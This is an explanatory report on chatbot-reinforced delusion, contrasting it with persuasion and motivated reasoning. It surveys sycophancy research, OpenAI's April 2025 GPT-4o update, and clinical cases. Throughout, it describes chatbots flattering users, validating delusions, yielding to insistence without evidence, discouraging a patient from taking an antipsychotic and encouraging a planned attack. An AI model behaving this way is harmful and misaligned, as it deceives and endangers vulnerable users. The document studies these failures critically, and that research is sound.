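# Distinguishing chatbot-reinforced delusion from ordinary persuasion and motivated reasoning

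## Chatbots that agree with their users, and the beliefs at issue

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and writes replies by predicting how a conversation is likely to continue. Since 2025, psychiatrists, journalists and support groups have described people who developed false, consuming beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. The popular name for this is "AI psychosis". But chatbots also change minds through ordinary argument, and many people consult them mainly to confirm what they already believe.

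Consider three invented people who use the same chatbot.

Marta opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering her city centre. On a campaign group's website, she talks to a chatbot that the group has instructed to argue for the charge. It gives her figures on traffic and bus times and answers her two objections. After twenty minutes, she thinks the charge is probably a good idea.

Devon also opposes the charge and intends to keep doing so. He asks the chatbot for ten reasons why such charges fail, but doesn't ask for any reasons on the other side. He reads the list with satisfaction and closes the window.

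Paul started by asking a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet. Over five weeks the conversation moved to his divorce, then physics, then the chatbot itself. He is now convinced that it is conscious and has chosen him to tell people so. He sleeps four hours a night. When his sister shows him the manufacturer's explanation of how the program works, he dismisses it as what the manufacturer would be expected to say.

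### The terms

A person's *credence* in a claim is their confidence that it is true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Marta's credence that the charge would do more good than harm might have gone from 0.3 to 0.6. Devon's stayed at 0.2 or fell a little. Paul's credence that the chatbot is conscious and chose him went from almost 0 to almost 1 and has stayed there.

The campaign group persuaded Marta through the chatbot. *Persuasion* is a change of belief that comes from messages arguing for a position the sender has chosen. The position can be true and the arguments good, and Marta may well be nearer the truth than she was.

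Devon's request is *confirmation-seeking*, which means asking for, or choosing, information likely to support what one already believes. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Devon would be doing this if he dismissed a good argument for the charge but would have accepted an equally good argument against it. The two habits usually go together, but a lawyer preparing one side of a case can seek confirmation without fooling herself.

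Paul has a *delusion*, or something very close to one: a fixed belief that persists despite conflicting evidence and that his culture does not explain. The exact definition is disputed, but the two main diagnostic manuals agree on the core. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 both require a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and the ICD-11 wording also excludes beliefs that are normal in the person's culture. *Psychosis* is the wider condition, a loss of contact with shared reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought.

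"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that appear or worsen with heavy chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, treat the construct as provisional and note that the available accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or thought disorder. The narrower term *chatbot-reinforced delusion* fits most of the reports better. It means a delusion that a chatbot's replies help to form, elaborate or keep in place, however the delusion began. As Olisaeloka and colleagues point out, an existing illness may drive a person to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse.

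### Why chatbots agree

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the truth. It arises as a by-product when companies turn a text predictor into an assistant that people like using.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start from a base model and train it further on good answers that people or other models have written. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include measures of whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether people like it. When the scores come from human ratings, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback,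 or RLHF.

Au Yeung and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate. Suppose a user writes that a vitamin cured her flu, and the model can either congratulate her or mention that flu usually clears up without help. If raters pick the congratulation 55 times in 100, training will favor agreement in that case, and likewise on thousands of otherwise unrelated prompts in which a user states an opinion. A slight preference among raters can thus become a settled habit in the model. Sycophancy appears in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which Au Yeung and colleagues take as a sign that it is common to current language models generally rather than specific to one developer's methods.

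A single agreeable reply probably does little damage. The length of a conversation matters because a chatbot generates each reply from everything said so far, including the user's claims and its own earlier agreement with them. By the fifth week, Paul's chat contains hundreds of lines in which both he and the chatbot treat the chatbot's consciousness as a settled fact, so its next replies will most likely do the same. A *delusional spiral* is a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising.

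Many chatbots now carry information from one chat into the next, so opening a new chat no longer guarantees a fresh start. OpenAI reported that this memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Users also respond to a chatbot's human-like manner. Au Yeung and colleagues describe an experiment in which users trusted a system more when it had a voice and when it called itself "I" instead of "the system". They also cite a study of 3,500 people in ten countries, 68% of whom rated OpenAI's GPT-4o model as human-like. That impression came from conversational flow and apparent understanding, not from views about machine consciousness. In a July 2026 YouGov poll they cite, between 10% and 20% of American adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. Many people therefore share Paul's belief that AI is conscious, so that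 belief cannot be what marks him as deluded. The signs of delusion are that he thinks the chatbot chose him and that nothing his sister shows him changes his mind.

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that these elements occur in a sequence. Everyday use builds trust, and the topics turn personal, often when the user is lonely or under strain. Because users fear judgement less, they share odd ideas that they might have kept from a friend, who would have pushed back. The sequence is plausible and matches many published accounts, but they assembled it from case reports, press stories and early clinical data and did not test it on data of their own.

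### From a hypothesis to a letter from 42 attorneys general

In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and no one had verified a case. He thought that the exchange feels like talking to a person while the user knows there is no person, and that this mismatch might feed delusions in such people. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, recalls that the warning sounded speculative at the time, and Østergaard called it a gut feeling.

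He then received letters from users and, more often, from their relatives. In July 2025 he submitted a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). By then he also believed that training on user feedback had made chatbots tend to confirm and praise whatever users bring to them. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk*, he says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions in people prone to mental illness, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until researchers have tested it. He called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

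Between the two editorials, OpenAI accidentally showed how the training problem works. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had some 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

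In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well in the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval. No pre-launch test tracked sycophancy specifically.

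User approval had therefore helped cause the fault and was then taken as evidence that the product was sound, so user satisfaction cannot be the basis for measuring harm from flattery. The update was in service for only a few days, which is too short to explain conversations that ran for weeks. Any link between sycophancy and delusions therefore has to involve the ordinary versions of these models as well.

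Press reports appeared in the same months. *Rolling Stone* published Miles Klee's article on people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies" in May 2025, the *New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's account of users whom ChatGPT's answers "sent spiraling" in June, and the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported further cases in July and August. These stories showed that such cases occur but could not show how common they are because, as Au Yeung and colleagues observe, dramatic cases are the most likely to reach a journalist and nobody has good data on heavy users who come to no harm. In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its 800 million users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate does not separate people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced from people who were unwell and happened to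 be using it.

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the makers of several companion apps. Forty-two joined, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The Attorneys General (2025) blamed "sycophantic and delusional outputs" for deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis, domestic violence and poisonings, and said that people without prior vulnerabilities were among those harmed. They named RLHF as a cause, citing OpenAI's account of the April update. They warned that the companies might be breaking laws on defective products and deceptive practices. They set out 16 demands and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. The demands included safety tests before release, a permanent warning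 on the screen where the user types, recall procedures, independent audits, and notice to any user who had received a harmful output.

The attorneys general use "delusional output" to mean any output that is false or likely to mislead, including one in which the program presents itself as a living being. A wrong date for a battle would qualify, as would Marta's traffic figures if the campaign group had falsified them. Psychiatrists instead apply "delusional" to a person's belief and how it stands up to evidence. A company could therefore count every delusional output, as the attorneys general define it, without knowing how many of its users were deluded.

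### Sycophancy in late 2026, and the question it leaves

Chatbots have remained sycophantic since the scandal. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decision problems, and the user leaned one way in half of the messages and the opposite way in the other half. Every model offered more considerations for the user's side than against it, and they found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

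Tests of only a model's first reply can miss most sycophancy, however. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user talk to each of eight recent models for five messages, repeating requests, pushing back and appealing to feelings or status. With no special instructions, the models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. The most common failure was giving in to insistence that came with no new evidence. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

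These percentages are not rates for everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models they tested, had handled badly. The test also covers only five replies, not relationships that span weeks and many sessions.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64% to 7%. It also made the replies colder. In a separate set of scenarios, the share of the model's replies that ignored or misrepresented what the user had confided rose from about 5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy still cut sycophancy to 25%, without making the replies colder. Companies can evidently reduce sycophancy a good deal, at least in a short conversation.

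How much that would help depends on the role sycophancy played in each of the three cases. It played none in Marta's, since the chatbot spent twenty minutes disagreeing with her. It made little difference in Devon's, because he had asked for one side only and an honest chatbot could have given him the same ten reasons. In Paul's, it may have been the main factor. But agreeable replies do not affect everyone as they seem to have affected him. Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together on average.

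Persuasion, motivated reasoning and chatbot-reinforced delusion may be one process, or three that call for different measures. They could be one process because in each case a chatbot's words affect how strongly someone believes something, and Devon's ten reasons could be the start of a spiral. If the three names only mark degrees, one scale could show how far a belief has moved and how false it now is. However, the three people seem to need different things. A better counter-argument might change Marta's mind, and Devon might learn something by asking a different question, but Paul has already heard the counter-argument from his sister.

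The answer determines what counts as *epistemic harm*, which is damage to a person's or institution's ability to form accurate beliefs and correct false ones. A survey that counted changed minds would include Marta, who may be better informed than before, and would not distinguish her from Paul. It would miss Devon, whose mind never changed.

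## What the clinical cases show

People in Paul's state sometimes go to hospital, unlike people whom a chatbot has merely persuaded about a traffic charge. Since late 2025, their doctors have published case reports, a few of which include the chat log alongside the medical history. These reports are good evidence that chatbot-reinforced delusion happens, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot made anyone ill.

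### Four roles for the chatbot

Flathers, Roux and Torous, who between them bring software engineering, psychiatry and personal experience of schizophrenia, argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 that "AI psychosis" lumps together cases that need different responses. They sort cases by the role the chatbot plays. Their abstract, on the website of Torous's Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, defines four roles and mentions four real cases:

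- A *catalyst* brings on new symptoms in someone who was healthy before. A father's question about the number pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and delusions about formulas that could alter reality.
- An *amplifier* worsens symptoms that a person already has. An Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis got worse when a chatbot's replies validated her distorted beliefs.
- A *co-author* helps to build a harmful story, which the person may then act on. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a companion chatbot had encouraged his plan.
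- An *object* is what the delusion is about. A Florida man lost access to a ChatGPT persona, and his grief ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

Torous himself classifies the Windsor break-in as a "co-author" case in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*. The other three pairings follow from the definitions.

The roles can overlap because they are defined by different things. The catalyst and amplifier roles depend on how well the person was beforehand, the co-author role on what the chatbot's replies contributed, and the object role on what the belief is about. Paul's chatbot is clearly the object of his delusion. It may also be the catalyst or an amplifier, and only his medical history could help decide which.

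Even a full history may not show what role the chatbot played. Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says the schizophrenia would probably develop even without the chatbot. He would call a chatbot a catalyst only if the person had been unlikely to fall ill without it, which requires judging what would have happened otherwise. He thinks such cases are very rare. When the news stories began, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came.

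### Patients with drugs or another illness in the background

The fullest published transcript is from a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department with his partner and a friend. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) traces his illness to a recreational event a week earlier, where he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, more psilocybin in liquid form, ketamine, cocaine and four beers. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness, though he had gambling debts and stress at work, and a parent had died a few years earlier. The doctors found that he had *mania*, meaning abnormally high mood and energy, with racing thoughts and little need for sleep. He believed that his brain had become perfect and that scientists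 ought to study its link with AI.

He had been talking at length to GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". When he asked whether he had "completed life", the answer was that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, the reply included the standard psychiatric point that mania usually brings a loss of insight, but added that he was checking in and wanting care, which turned the point into a reason for thinking he was well. He also asked ChatGPT whether its answers were correct, and the reply was that they were correct for his situation.

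The chatbot flattered him in some replies, but in others it advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had just prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. The doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had receded. He later spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital. He was mildly manic when he arrived and stopped olanzapine against medical advice, but he still recovered.

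Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The refusal of treatment seems easier to trace to ChatGPT, since the transcript contains the advice and the patient gave it as a reason. But he refused the same drug again weeks later, when his care plan restricted chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without ChatGPT. He thinks the technology amplified his vulnerability, and he noticed that another language model, given the same prompt, suggested seeing a doctor. That is a fair point about design, but a prompt pasted into a new chat lacks the long conversation that preceded it.

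*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a case with less information available. The patient, a 41-year-old man, called the police from a hotel because he felt "spooked" and believed that unseen forces were targeting him over his freelance work with AI. Anabolic steroids and cannabis had made him psychotic before, and tests supported his father's report that he was using both. He had been working increasingly long hours with AI tools on what he called "quantum research", and sleeping very little. He declined admission, did not meet the state's criteria for compulsory treatment, and left the next day, and his later course is unknown.

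Caldwell and Ho suspect a loop in which more hours with AI cut into the patient's sleep and the lost sleep worsened his symptoms. They quote no chat logs, so we cannot know whether any reply encouraged him. His delusions were about AI, but that alone does not make them chatbot-reinforced. People have long had delusions about radio and television, and Torous remarks that nobody blames those for causing psychosis.

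Sleep also matters in the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports that she had a fast pulse, a slight fever and grandiose delusions, believed that other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, it suggested that she had supernatural powers.

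Fever with confusion can mean a physical illness that affects the brain, so paediatricians admitted her and investigated extensively. They found no underlying physical disease, though she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home that included olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after her first hospital visit, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, an illness of recurring mania and depression.

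Her diagnosis, her earlier anxiety and low mood, and a family history of mood disorder make it likely that she had an illness with its own course. But she recalled staying up for five hours at night with the chatbot, "like a replacement friend", and lost sleep can set off mania in people prone to it. The chatbot could have harmed her by keeping her awake, even if every reply had been accurate.

### The woman looking for her brother

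*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood language models well but had never used a chatbot. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been manic or psychotic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

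After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly for mundane queries and partly to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and asked it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. In other replies, it listed his traces online and described "digital resurrection tools" as "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

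Hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, speaking fast, and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. On the third, cariprazine, her delusions resolved completely, and she went home after seven days.

The next part of her case is the closest thing to an experiment in any of these reports. Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred, but her account had moved to the newer GPT-5, and she found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, having lost sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She needed three days in hospital,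 and cariprazine worked again.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the first log that ChatGPT helped the delusion form and was not just its subject. They also acknowledge that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. She had lost sleep and was taking the stimulant both times, but ChatGPT strongly encouraged her delusions only the first time. The second episode doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first, because by the second the belief about her brother already existed and only had to return, and she was no longer taking the drug that had suppressed it.

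### A student with no history of mental illness

Drugs, medication or an existing disorder might account for the episodes in all four of these patients. In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists described a man in his twenties to whom none of these applied. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he was physically healthy and used no drugs except a little alcohol socially. But he was under strain, because he had a master's thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

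The patient had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks. About three months before his admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that the response came from something that knew him. Over the next four weeks, a system of beliefs took shape in the chat. He believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", that dated back to the beginning of the universe, and that he had a method of predicting stock markets that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT's replies linked these ideas to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. After he contacted several prominent politicians, his family brought him to hospital.

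The patient agreed to stay in hospital, then tried to leave, and the doctors detained him and injected a sedative. He went home on the fifth day and never took the olanzapine they had prescribed. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after discharge his delusions had gone, and at seven months he was well and in a full-time job.

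This is the strongest candidate among the published cases for a chatbot acting as a catalyst. The patient's heavy use of ChatGPT came before the change his family noticed, whereas the man who took psilocybin did so before his long conversations. A smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, though his family remembered him sleeping less on a trip near the start. The patient is sure the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, though they grant that they cannot know how the spring would have gone otherwise.

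The chatbot may not have been a catalyst. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, sometimes after a period of strain, and handing over 200 pages of diary might have been an early sign of one. If he later became manic without a chatbot, the case for a catalyst would be considerably weaker, but seven months is too short a time to tell whether he will.

The chatbot's part in his illness almost went unrecorded. He had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions in which the reporters said they had failed to find a Danish case, and he wrote to the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that, and it settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

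### A psychosis that came from a chemical

A chatbot can also lead to psychosis without reinforcing any delusion. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and was hallucinating within a day. His doctors used blood tests to trace the psychosis to sodium bromide, which he had bought online and used instead of table salt for three months. He wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, and he said that ChatGPT had offered bromide as an alternative without a warning. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3, and at toxic levels bromide can cause psychosis in anyone. He recovered after he stopped taking it and received fluids, nutritional support and a temporary antipsychotic.

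The doctors never saw the conversation, but by the patient's own account it was about salt, not his neighbour. He had an ordinary false belief about chloride, while the delusion about his neighbour was a symptom of bromide poisoning. The same advice in a magazine would have harmed him just as much, and a less flattering chatbot would have helped him only if it also gave better information about bromide. This is a case of bad medical advice, but a count of every psychosis "linked to" a chatbot would include it.

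### Searches of hospital records

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. But doctors write up the cases they find striking, so case reports give little idea of what is typical. Searching the notes of every patient in a health service avoids this selection bias.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The records included more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two of the researchers read them all. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11. In 6, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm, and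 5 had used it to fixate on calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Staff in Denmark do not routinely ask patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that many more patients had trouble of this kind. He also suspects that such notes became more common over time partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. But the notes will have missed even more of the patients who use ChatGPT harmlessly, for recipes for example, since they have no reason to mention it. The true number of harmed patients is therefore likely well above 38, but the proportion of chatbot users who are harmed could be well below 38 in 126.

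In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, Bergson and colleagues ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they identified 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 who had received mental health care since December 2022. That is 0.013% of patients in care for any mental health problem, not of people with psychosis or people who use chatbots.

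Their comparison groups are more informative than the percentage. The preprint of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains that the search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters read the notes and put 28 patients in the "AI psychosis" group. Another 17 had used AI with no apparent bearing on their illness, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot. The search therefore found as many patients with delusions about AI and no recorded chatbot use as patients whose psychosis the raters linked to a chatbot. A delusion about AI is not enough to show that a chatbot reinforced it. (Some of the patients with no recorded use may well have used a chatbot without anybody writing it down.)

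Seventeen of the patients with "AI psychosis" (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 (29%) of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks that people whose psychosis is just beginning turn to a chatbot because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That seems plausible, but the difference could also arise because doctors take their most thorough history when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they are more likely to learn about chatbot use and record it.

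The raters also assigned the four roles of Flathers, Roux and Torous. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 64% of the 28 cases and as the object in 21%, which leaves about four patients for catalyst and co-author together. Seventeen patients were in a first episode and 18 were in the amplifier group, so at least seven must have been in both. A first episode is compatible with the amplifier role if milder symptoms had begun before the chatbot was involved. But Torous, in the Harvard Gazette, reserves that role for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Under his narrower definition, those seven would need another role, and some might be catalysts. The finding that catalysts are rare therefore depends partly on how the raters defined an amplifier, and nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

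In 24 of the 28 cases, the patient came for treatment after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's sycophancy, which fits the timing. Over the same period, many more people started using chatbots and many more doctors heard of "AI psychosis", which could also explain the pattern.

### Reports from a support group and from the press

Hospital records leave out people who never reach a psychiatrist. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, hears from some of them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Only 55 of the reports mention that the user saw a health professional.

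The raters found delusions in 102 of the reports. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of these and persecutory ones in 35. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47), compared with religious beliefs (18), mystical ideas about technology (17) and scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries (16). Across all 185 reports, more than half described isolation, a third a broken relationship and a sixth a lost job. Relatives or friends reported four suicides.

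In 50 of the 102 reports with delusions, the writer described the chatbot validating the belief. The other 52 are not evidence that chatbots stayed neutral or objected, since many accounts were brief and only three of the 185 reports mention a chatbot challenging a belief. The raters also had no chat logs to check the descriptions against.

People who came to no harm had no reason to fill in the form, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots do harm. The form's wording may also have shaped the answers. The version for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real. That belief appears in 41 of their 90 accounts and in 16 of the 95 that users wrote themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest instead that such gaps arise because people in the middle of a delusion often do not recognise it as one,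 or because relatives write in about more severe cases.

The form also affects the figures on earlier illness. Relatives and friends were not asked about previous psychiatric diagnoses, so the 32% of all reports that mention one may understate how common they were. Among users who wrote for themselves, 52 of 95 had a previous diagnosis, including 8 with a psychotic disorder.

Cases reported in the press are similar. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises an earlier survey by Morrin and others of 20 cases from the media. The recurring themes were spiritual awakening, the AI's sentience and romantic attachment to it. Morrin and others also proposed a typical path from everyday use to "epistemic drift", a gradual movement away from shared reality, and then to acting on the belief. The Danish student's illness followed that path closely.

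The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if the sources were independent. People who wrote to the Human Line Project could compare their experience with months of press coverage, and the student contacted a journalist after reading such an article. Morrin is also an author of the press survey, the Human Line analysis and the report on the man who took psilocybin. Relatives and reporters who know how a story ended will naturally look for its beginnings in the first innocent questions.

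### Whether it would have happened anyway

Some of these patients would probably have become ill even without a chatbot. The man who took psilocybin had used enough drugs and lost enough sleep to become manic without one. Caldwell and Ho's patient had been psychotic on the same substances before. The 13-year-old would probably have had a first episode of bipolar disorder eventually, though perhaps not then. The woman looking for her brother is harder to judge, because ChatGPT encouraged her a good deal in her first episode, but her second needed little encouragement. The student is the most likely to have stayed well without a chatbot.

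Recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot was reinforcing the delusion, because doctors usually changed several things at once. The man who took psilocybin lost access to ChatGPT in the same weeks that he stopped taking drugs, slept properly and started olanzapine. The student's apparent improvement on the ward is also weak evidence, because he was hiding his symptoms by the time he left. His case might otherwise have been a cleaner test, since he kept using ChatGPT there and its replies kept confirming his beliefs.

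The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes these illnesses as familiar psychopathology in a contemporary form, in which an interactive program makes it easier to collude with a delusion. This fits most of the patients but leaves open how much the collusion harms them. Even if the man who took psilocybin would have become manic regardless, he might not have concluded that his brain had a special link with AI, or had advice at hand on how to promote his revelations. A chatbot that did not cause a psychosis could still make the delusion more elaborate, prolong it, or delay treatment.

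To measure that, researchers would have to follow heavy chatbot users and other people at the same stage of illness, and record what they believed and for how long. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people forward in time. The case reports and series so far all begin with someone who was already ill, or with a relative who believed that a chatbot had done harm.

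## What counts as a delusion, and the dispute over the name "AI psychosis"

The Vanderbilt raters and those who read the reports to the Human Line Project had to decide which beliefs were delusions before they could count them. Psychiatry has a working definition, but every part of it has exceptions, and several of these come up among people who talk to chatbots.

The DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American manual, describes delusions twice. Its glossary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), defines a delusion as a false belief about external reality, based on a faulty inference. The person keeps the belief despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else thinks. The glossary exempts beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of faith. The chapter on psychotic disorders requires only a fixed belief that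 resists contrary evidence. The belief need not be false, which is also the case in the ICD-11.

Much of this goes back to the German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who in 1913 gave three marks of a delusion: the person is certain of it, nothing corrects it (he called this *incorrigibility*), and its content is impossible or false. Jaspers meant these as practical guides. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought it "superficial and wrong" to reduce delusions to false beliefs that nobody can correct.

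Spitzer (1990), in *On defining delusions*, traced the DSM's definition of the time to these marks. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, report his objection that a delusion can lack any one of them. A patient's certainty can come and go. *Understanding delusions* notes that fixity also varies widely between patients. Some delusions are so vague or so well defended that no evidence could count against them. The content can also be true. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who is sure the authorities are watching him, finds proof in every trivial event, and happens to be under surveillance. Spitzer kept certainty and incorrigibility, and proposed a definition that ignores whether the belief is true.

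### A wife who was right

The usual example of a true delusion is a jealous husband. Suppose his wife is having an affair, and he concludes this from the order of the coats in the hall. The coats were no evidence of it, and he would have been just as sure if she had been faithful.

Parsapoor and Sayyah (2026), in *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, describe a case from Iran that is harder to judge. A 42-year-old mother of two had been convinced for four years that her husband was unfaithful, pointing to changes in his routine and unexplained spending. He denied everything, and psychiatrists diagnosed a delusional disorder. Over the next six years they tried three antipsychotics, for six to nine months each, but none had any real effect on her belief. They then tried electroconvulsive therapy. After the first session, her husband asked to see the psychiatrist alone. He admitted to a relationship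 of more than five years and a secret second marriage, and demanded that the psychiatrist stop the treatment and not tell his wife.

Parsapoor and Sayyah think that several features still favour the diagnosis, including her distress and the large conclusion she drew from small clues. This seems to overstate the case for the diagnosis, because a secret second marriage would produce the changes in routine and spending that she noticed, and she had functioned normally at work and socially. But the dates leave some doubt. Her belief was about ten years old when her husband confessed to an affair of "over 5 years", so she may have become convinced before the affair began, unless there was an earlier one.

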